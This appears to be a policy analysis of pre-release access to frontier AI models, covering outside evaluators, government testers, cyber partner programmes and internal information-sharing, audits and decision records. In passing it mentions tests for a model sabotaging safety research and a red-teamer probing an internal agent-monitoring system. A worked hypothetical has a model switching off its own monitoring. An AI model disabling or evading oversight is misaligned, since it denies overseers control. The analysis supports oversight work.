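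By early December, Anthropic had delivered most of what it promised for one evaluator, while OpenAI had signed agreements with METR and others that the researchers it dismissed considered inadequate. The promises may also have some political backing, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

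The November assessment does not show how well the new arrangement works. McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded evaluators, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic can redact less under the embedded team's terms, but the difference may be small in practice if the categories it may redact cover the details of how it trains its models. The first report by the six METR employees should make this clearer, especially if METR contests a redaction.

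Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators place permanent examiners in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that banks get much larger teams and said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If 300 employees each wrote one relevant document a week, each of the six would have to read ten every working day to cover them all, before running any tests. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the announcement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because six people who can choose where to look may find serious problems but cannot show that there are no others.

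### Who sets the terms

Experts told Reuters that they doubted evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's methods could invite another next time. An evaluator that wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to be careful about criticising the developer, even if the developer never asks for a favourable report.

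METR has openly acknowledged this pressure. In the four-company pilot, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. In its OpenAI work, METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It says this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, and that it also changed the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports.

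This candour helps readers interpret the reports, but they cannot correct for a bias whose size they do not know. Nothing is lost if METR drops a claim because the evidence is weak, but dropping a true and important claim because the evidence falls just short of proof could be a serious loss. Readers could not tell from the published reports which had happened.

The main defense of voluntary access is that it creates precedents. METR called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent for independent investigations of incidents, and the terms of access have improved over time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces an earlier statement in which METR described its work for developers as informal pilots without formal access commitments. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted, including details of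 a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and wrote that the redactions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. By early 2026 four companies had accepted a public report that they could not veto, and by October Anthropic had also agreed that METR could dispute redactions publicly.

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer some historical support for this reply, pointing out that banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and only later became binding law. But even an evaluator with complete access and full freedom to publish would have to persuade someone else to stop a release.

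The precedents support evaluators' right to publish conclusions more strongly than their right to publish evidence. Another developer could cite Anthropic's November redactions as a precedent for withholding its own most informative evidence. Voluntary access also reveals nothing about companies that refuse it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. If more developers took part and gave up the right to leave silently, that would be a sign of progress.

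## Which governments, investors and customers get access before release

Besides METR and other evaluators, the outsiders who may get access to AI models before release include government agencies, investors, cloud companies and selected customers. Their access ranges from months of using a model to a single briefing about it, and nearly all of them get it through a contract or an invitation. Laws give some officials a right to information, but often only after a developer's staff have started using the model or after the public has it.

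### Who got Claude Mythos Preview, and in what order

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Some outside testers also had access before the announcement, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, which used pre-release snapshots to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research.

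Anthropic next gave access to 11 outside launch partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join if they met its security requirements.

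Other institutions only heard about the model. ARY News' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* reported in April that regulators expected to brief British banks, insurers and exchanges on the risks. A bank that got only the briefing would know that attackers might soon find flaws in its systems, but unlike JPMorganChase, a launch partner, it could not use the model to look for them.

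The public could read Anthropic's test results for Mythos Preview from 7 April but could not use the model. The nearest public equivalent was Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of a later model, Mythos 5. Going by the dates in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Fable 5 came out on about 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

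| Who | When in 2026 | What they received | On what basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | From 24 February | Use of an early version | Anthropic's decision |
| Outside testers, including government bodies | Before 7 April | Use of the model for tests | Agreement with Anthropic |
| 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Announced on 7 April | Use for cybersecurity only | Invitation, with contract terms |
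| The public | 7 April | Test results, but no use of the model | Partly Anthropic's safety policy |
| British banks, insurers and exchanges | Planned for April | A briefing on the risks | Meeting with regulators |
| About 150 more organisations | Announced on 2 June | Use of the model | Invitation, with security requirements |

### Government testers in the United States

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after public release. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. It had no permanent legal standing,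 so its access depended on the companies' consent.

These testers can receive more than ordinary customers do. CAISI said that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says it gave government testers prototypes of its safeguards before putting them into use.

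The public may learn little from this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute did publish findings on one model, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

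On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a second voluntary route for government access before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give federal agencies access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Agencies can therefore see a model before selected customers do, and possibly long before the public. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn everything the government found about its model.

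The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers only closed models, which developers do not let others download. It requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Testing a near-final version gives better evidence of what the public will get, but leaves the developer less time to change it if the tests go badly.

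Outsiders cannot tell how many developers take part. The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Congressional Research Service warned that the sensitive details agencies collect could attract attackers.

### How voluntary the US arrangement is

The executive order explicitly does not require developers to get a licence or approval before release. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorised it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the government looked at GPT-6 Astra before its release and did not ask for changes.

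But the government has influenced releases in other ways. About three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the administration barred foreigners from using it, citing national security and a possible way around the model's safeguards. It lifted this restriction in July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

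These episodes make the framework look less voluntary than it is on paper. A developer can decline a 30-day review without breaking any rule, but it may worry about facing export restrictions or losing government contracts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the government could have some real authority over releases without formal authority. That is an inference, since no public record shows an official threatening a developer that refused a review. Conner (2026) goes further in *The Many Open Questions* and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

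### Britain and the EU wait

In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before releasing it to approved partners on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Comparable US organisations did get access. The UK government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

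Anthropic's reason for doing this is not public, but a report later that month suggests a possible one. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites *Politico*'s account that the White House had asked both companies to withhold three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy might also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, but *Politico*'s sources were talking about the later models.

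Even a rule that merely gives the United States access first could leave Britain with too little time for testing. Suppose a developer gives a model to US agencies on 1 October and plans to launch it on 5 November. If the agencies use all 30 days, the UK's AI Security Institute receives the model on 31 October and has five days to test it before launch. After its first year, the institute estimated in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Its most thorough studies took several weeks.

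The delay could also make the testing worse. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said the UK institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth", so governments should make independent testing compulsory.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer for access than the UK institute usually does. Anthropic offered it access in late May, but they spent months negotiating the terms, and US limits on foreign users complicated the talks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, but ENISA would not get access to it.

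### What officials can demand by law

ENISA had to negotiate for access, but the European Commission now has legal powers to evaluate models. According to TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), the Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026 if a developer's documentation is insufficient or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API (a connection between computer programs) or to source code. It cannot use these powers to test a model before it is on the market.

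US state laws apply before release because they cover internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The public cannot obtain these summaries through public-records requests. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, puts a new office within the Department of Financial Services in charge of oversight.

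Maheshwari and colleagues explain that both state laws and the EU's Code of Practice require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. But a regular report can come too late, after the model has already been announced. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. If a developer that reports every 13 weeks did the same, and internal use was equally likely to begin at any point in the reporting cycle, the chance of a report falling due before the announcement would be only 46% (6/13).

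Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Officials would then learn about the model at about the same time as the developer's staff got access. Only regulators would see some details, such as signs of threats from insiders. A summary still would not let officials test the model themselves, so they would have to rely on the developer's evaluations.

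### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Developers keep most of their contracts with investors and cloud companies private. Some of Microsoft's rights are public because it and OpenAI announced them in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and to its confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. The companies counted models intended only for internal use as part of this research, so Microsoft may have had a claim to some models that the public would never see. The companies may have changed these terms since.

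The announcement did not mention evaluation results. The best evidence that Microsoft has seen such results is the Deployment Safety Board, through which the two companies reviewed models together in 2022. Microsoft's members almost certainly needed some safety information for these reviews, but no public record shows exactly what they received or whether they would receive it today.

Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also supply it with computing power. According to court documents that became public in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Google therefore had no formal way to learn about a release through the board, though its cloud contract could still have given it rights to information.

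The US Federal Trade Commission examined the partnerships of all three cloud companies in a January 2025 report. It found that such deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. That information might include evaluation results, but this is a guess. A cloud company that plans to sell a model from launch day has to prepare its systems beforehand, so some of its engineers presumably know the release date, but they do not need to know the model's safety test results.

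The Glasswing list does not show whether investors get special treatment. At least four of the 11 launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. Much of the world also depends on their software, chips or cloud services, so Anthropic had good reason to include them anyway. It also chose the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. To test for favouritism, a researcher would need a list of organisations that asked for access and were refused. If investors got access more often than equally important companies that had not invested, their investment would be a likelier explanation for that access.

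### Early access for defenders

Restricted cyber programmes give some customers a model, or some of its abilities, before others. Businesses in OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, received Astra on 3 September, before ordinary ChatGPT subscribers, but their version blocked its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had reserved the model's advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it later through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

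These customers can use the model, but nothing public suggests that they also see the developer's unpublished test results. They may discover things the developer's tests missed, as Anthropic's own staff did when using Mythos Preview.

The main argument for such programmes is that defenders need a head start. Anthropic expects abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread soon, possibly to people who will not use them safely. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity software flaws in the programme's first two months.

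Partners need time to repair the flaws they find, so the length of the head start matters. About nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. If partners found flaws at a steady rate over that time and took six weeks to repair each one, they would have repaired only those found in the first three weeks, a third of the total, before the public got a comparable model. Safeguards on the public model could give partners longer, unless attackers found a way around the safeguards. The 150 organisations invited on 2 June had only about a week before Fable 5 came out.

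Early access also gives the chosen organisations an advantage over their competitors. A bank that can check its systems first may suffer fewer attacks, and a security company may be able to sell what it learns. Anthropic has given general criteria for Glasswing, such as maintaining critical software and meeting security requirements. But far more than 200 organisations could probably satisfy these criteria, and Anthropic does not appear to have published how it chose among eligible organisations.

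The US government has explained its choices even less. Under the executive order, developers and the government select the trusted partners together. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the list, or the thresholds that determine which models need review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while companies that officials did not invite to the August meetings had to guess what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that organisations on the left and right have jointly asked the administration to publish the framework.

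There is a reasonable case for keeping some partners' names secret, because attackers could use a full list to identify companies that had not yet checked their software. This does not justify hiding the selection criteria or the number of applicants refused. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government could publish how many of these organizations have received a model, and how long after the largest companies they received it, without naming them.

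## Wide or narrow sharing inside a developer: proposals and trade-offs

Employees usually learn about an AI model long before most outsiders do, but the developer still has to decide how much each employee should see. Compartmentalisation limits information to the staff who need it, which protects secrets but leaves fewer people able to notice mistakes. Anthropic moved in this direction in July 2026, when it began guaranteeing access to its full Risk Report to at least 200 employees rather than to a whole class of staff.

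### Why a developer might share less

An intruder who takes over one employee's account can read everything that employee can. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, so every employee could have read the stolen details.

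OpenAI also kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of projects unrelated to their own. The repository's complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it for them. In July 2026 three security researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the repository. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository does not contain model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

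Employees sometimes steal information from their own companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Prosecutors have also accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, the engineer had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

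The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. Suppose each employee who can read a document has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of leaking it or losing it to an intruder. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 4% with 200 readers and 63% with 5,000.

Some safety information is also dangerous to share widely. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues warn that describing a developer's defences against malicious employees could show those employees how to get around them. They recommend sending this material to regulators in a separate confidential annex.

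### Why it might share more

More readers also catch more mistakes. If each reader has a 1% chance of spotting a particular error in a risk report, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 18% with 20 readers and 87% with 200. Going from 20 readers to 200 therefore raises the chance of catching the error by nearly 70 percentage points and, on the earlier figures, raises the risk of a leak by less than 4. Going from 200 to 5,000 raises the chance of catching the error by only 13 points and the risk of a leak by 59.

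These figures support a rule like Anthropic's, but they rest on the assumption that all readers are equally useful. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate that 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full time on safety. The first three companies said the estimate was too low, and Anthropic added that it had safety work in all its key teams. If so, a list of readers limited to people with safety titles would leave out many who could recognise an error.

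Staff can also put pressure on executives. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that developers fear their employees will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. 200 readers may be too few to create this pressure. They could find the error, but they are only 4% of the staff in a company of 5,000, and colleagues who have not seen the evidence may not support them.

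Stix and colleagues worry that secrecy about internal models could also let a small group with sole access to a very capable system use it to gain economic or political power before anyone else noticed.

Compartmentalisation also slows ordinary work. When OpenAI tightened its rules, one person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company later began granting access project by project.

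### Weights, results, conclusions and decisions

Much of the disagreement disappears when a developer makes separate rules for different kinds of information.

| Information | Harm if it leaks | What staff could check with it | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief could run the model without safeguards, and the developer could not get it back | Very little that they could not check by using the model | Very few people, none of whom can copy the weights alone |
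| Raw test results | Severe for some biological and hacking tests, slight for many others | Whether the test worked and whether the summary is fair | Specialists from several teams, with dangerous passages restricted |
| Risk conclusions | Mostly commercial harm or embarrassment | Whether the conclusions fit what staff have seen, and whether public claims are accurate | All staff |
| Decision records | Commercial harm, and pressure on people who objected | Whether anyone answered an objection | All staff see the decision and the reasons, but only directors and reviewers see objectors' names |

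In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) put evaluation results and model weights in the most sensitive of their four categories. But a developer can summarise a result or remove a dangerous passage from it, which it cannot do with weights. It can also let people read raw material without letting them take a copy. OpenAI, for instance, let the evaluator Apollo Research inspect two models' raw reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate.

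The designs of new models, which were also at issue in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, are a harder case because they are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A developer could still tell all its staff, without explaining why, that a new model's reasoning is harder to read.

### Auditors who report to the board

Directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) recommends a team of internal auditors who are independent of the executives and report directly to the board, as is common in banking. They would fill the assurance role in the EU's Code of Practice. If a chief risk officer told the board that a model was safe, the head of audit would tell the directors how far to trust the method behind that claim.

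Auditors could sit in on discussions of test results and question convenient interpretations, especially where the people testing a model also built it. They could also take reports from employees who do not trust their managers.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The link may exist partly because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Fraud is also easier to define than a dangerous ability in an AI model, so auditors may be better at checking whether staff followed a testing procedure than whether the procedure was adequate.

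*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) noted that medium-sized AI research companies usually had no internal audit team. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole. They consider a governance audit the cheapest kind, because it relies mainly on interviews and documents, and the kind whose findings stay relevant longest.

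However, an audit of documents alone can miss a lot. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it left known security flaws unrepaired. Auditors also need incident records and frank conversations with staff, which take time and expose more secrets.

Audits are also slow. Gomez and colleagues put a rapid review at six to eight weeks and the gap between major model releases at about 110 days. An auditor who examined one release a year would miss about two-thirds of them.

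### A separate board for internal use

Stix and colleagues propose that one group test a model and another decide whether to approve it for internal use. An internal deployment team would run the tests, set technical limits and write a report. A board, preferably of independent outsiders, would then decide whether staff could use the model and, if so, which staff and for what purposes. For example, security researchers might get full access and sales staff none. Everyone with access would first receive a system card explaining what the model could do.

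The proposal restricts use of the model but gives its users more information. It is meant to prevent a developer from starting risky internal use on the judgement of people eager to begin. The drawbacks are that research slows and more outsiders know about unreleased models. A developer that trains a new snapshot every week could hardly convene a part-time board for each one, so it would also need a rule for which changes require fresh approval.

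Stix and colleagues drew on US rules for other dangerous products. Laboratories that handle certain biological agents and toxins need security and biosafety plans, and rules on new chemicals cover how many people may receive them during test marketing. Governments enforce those rules, but a developer could overrule or dissolve a board it had set up.

Technology companies' outside ethics boards have a poor record, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier. Google closed one a week after announcing it, after protests about its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the 11 board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. To avoid a repeat, an AI developer would have to bind itself not to start using a model internally without the board's consent.

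### A record of who decided and who objected

A committee can approve a release without any one person having to answer for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers write a record before they act on any important decision. The record would name the people who supplied the evidence, those who objected and the person who decided, and note whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The developer would later add what happened.

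An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary naming the decision-maker but not the objectors. The record would also show whether the decision-maker accepted, rejected or ignored each objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after an objection is more informative than the number of releases stopped. OpenAI's safety committee has formally delayed two models, for example, but outsiders do not know how many other plans changed because of its questions.

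The proposal borrows from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line without punishment. It also borrows from rocket launches, where each station reports in turn beforehand and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. That works only if someone at a station knows about the doubts, and the engineers who warned about Challenger's O-rings worked for a contractor. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected 50 such precedents, but these analogies do not show that the record would work at an AI developer. Three of the paper's four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

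Keeping the record would take some time, because it would have to cover earlier choices as well as the release itself. If a release involved 300 such choices and each took half an hour to write up, the record would take 150 hours, which a large developer could easily spare. Security may be a bigger concern, since a full record of objections would also list the model's known weaknesses.

### Telling outsiders about internal use

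Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. Four disclosures come first:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
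- what safeguards it has for internal models
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

A public summary is mainly meant to let outsiders judge risks they cannot currently see, but it would also reach employees whom compartmentalisation had excluded. If a developer claimed that experts reviewed 90% of changes, an engineer whose team had not had a review for months would have reason to ask questions.

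*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that drug companies already report to their regulator before and during trials. In AI, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. This is some evidence for showing safeguards to a skilled outsider, and weaker evidence for publishing them.

Besides the risks to secrets and reputation, disclosure could alarm competitors into moving faster if it showed a developer was putting much more computing power into internal research. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer might search less thoroughly for problems it would have to report, and that outsiders may be unable to verify what it tells them.

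### A worrying result three days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, an evaluation engineer finds that the model switched off its own monitoring in 4 of 50 long working sessions. The previous snapshot never did this in 50 sessions. If the two snapshots were equally likely to do this, there would still be a 6% chance that all four cases came from the new one, so the result could be chance. Running 500 more sessions and reading the transcripts would take five days.

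Under a typical arrangement today, the engineer tells a manager, who orders the new test. The safety committee has already read its report on the model, so the manager writes one line to say that the difference is not statistically significant. This is accurate, and nobody asks for more. The chief executive releases the model on Thursday, and the board hears about the result at its next briefing, if at all.

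Internal auditors could not finish a review by Thursday. They could help if they had noticed months earlier that the developer had no rule for late results and had persuaded the board to demand one. The engineer could also call the head of audit, who could call a director that evening. This would fail if the engineer did not know to do this, or if neither the head of audit nor the director could tell whether 4 in 50 was serious.

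If the developer had a separate board for internal use, the deployment team might have found the behaviour weeks earlier. If the behaviour appeared only in the latest snapshot, the board could withdraw permission for staff to use the model. But the board proposed by Stix and colleagues would decide only on internal use, so the developer could ban its own staff from using a model and sell it to the public the next day, unless its rules linked the two decisions.

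A decision record would require the chief executive to write down the engineer's objection, and the reason for rejecting it, before the release, which might make a short delay more attractive. But if a manager's order for another test does not count as a decision, the chief executive may never see the objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by including in the record choices such as which incidents staff class as minor.

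A quarterly disclosure would come too late to affect Thursday's release. But if the developer had already published specific steps it would take if a model disabled its monitoring, rather than just a promise to "take appropriate action", the engineer could hold managers to those steps on Monday.

In every version, someone has to decide what to do while the result is unclear. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing in advance which checks must finish before a developer takes the next step, much as stock exchanges set in advance the price fall that stops trading. The release would then wait for the 500 sessions unless an executive openly overrode the rule. The rule could still fail if it listed particular tests and left out the engineer's.

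### Delay, box-ticking, blame and dependence

The delay from such a rule could be small. If one release in four produced an unclear late result, and each result took five days to check, the average delay would be 1.25 days, or about 1% of the 110 days between major releases. The larger danger is that managers would stop looking for problems in the last week before release. A developer could reduce this danger by choosing the final tests in advance and assigning them to people outside the product team.

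Superficial compliance with a safety policy is harder to prevent. Schuett expects that staff may resort to it when a pause would be very expensive, and wants auditors to attend meetings and interview people as well as read documents. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for evidence that someone has used the power to stop a release, or tested it in front of an independent observer. A developer could run a drill by planting a fake alarming result and timing how long it took to reach a director. If the policy required prompt notice and the result took nine days to arrive, the board would know that the procedure did not work in practice.

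Naming decision-makers could make them too cautious, like surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing very sick patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to ask whether the decision-maker considered the evidence and answered the warnings, even if the outcome was bad. They also want the named person to be senior, which makes it harder to blame a junior employee. Objectors are harder to protect. If only six people knew about a result, their manager could probably guess who had complained, so objectors would need protection against retaliation as well as anonymity.

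Reviewers may also go easy on the people who pay them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts, and both firms collapsed. NASA tries to avoid lenient reviewing of critical software by giving the checking team its own technical staff, managers and budget. An AI developer's internal auditors would struggle to be fully independent, especially if they owned shares in the company. Outside firms have conflicts of interest too, because they may hope to sell the developer other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, so that at least no single group does all the checking.

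Sharing the auditors' conclusions with all staff would take little effort and add another safeguard. The engineer who found the four sessions in which the model switched off its monitoring would notice if an audit report left them out, while directors might not.
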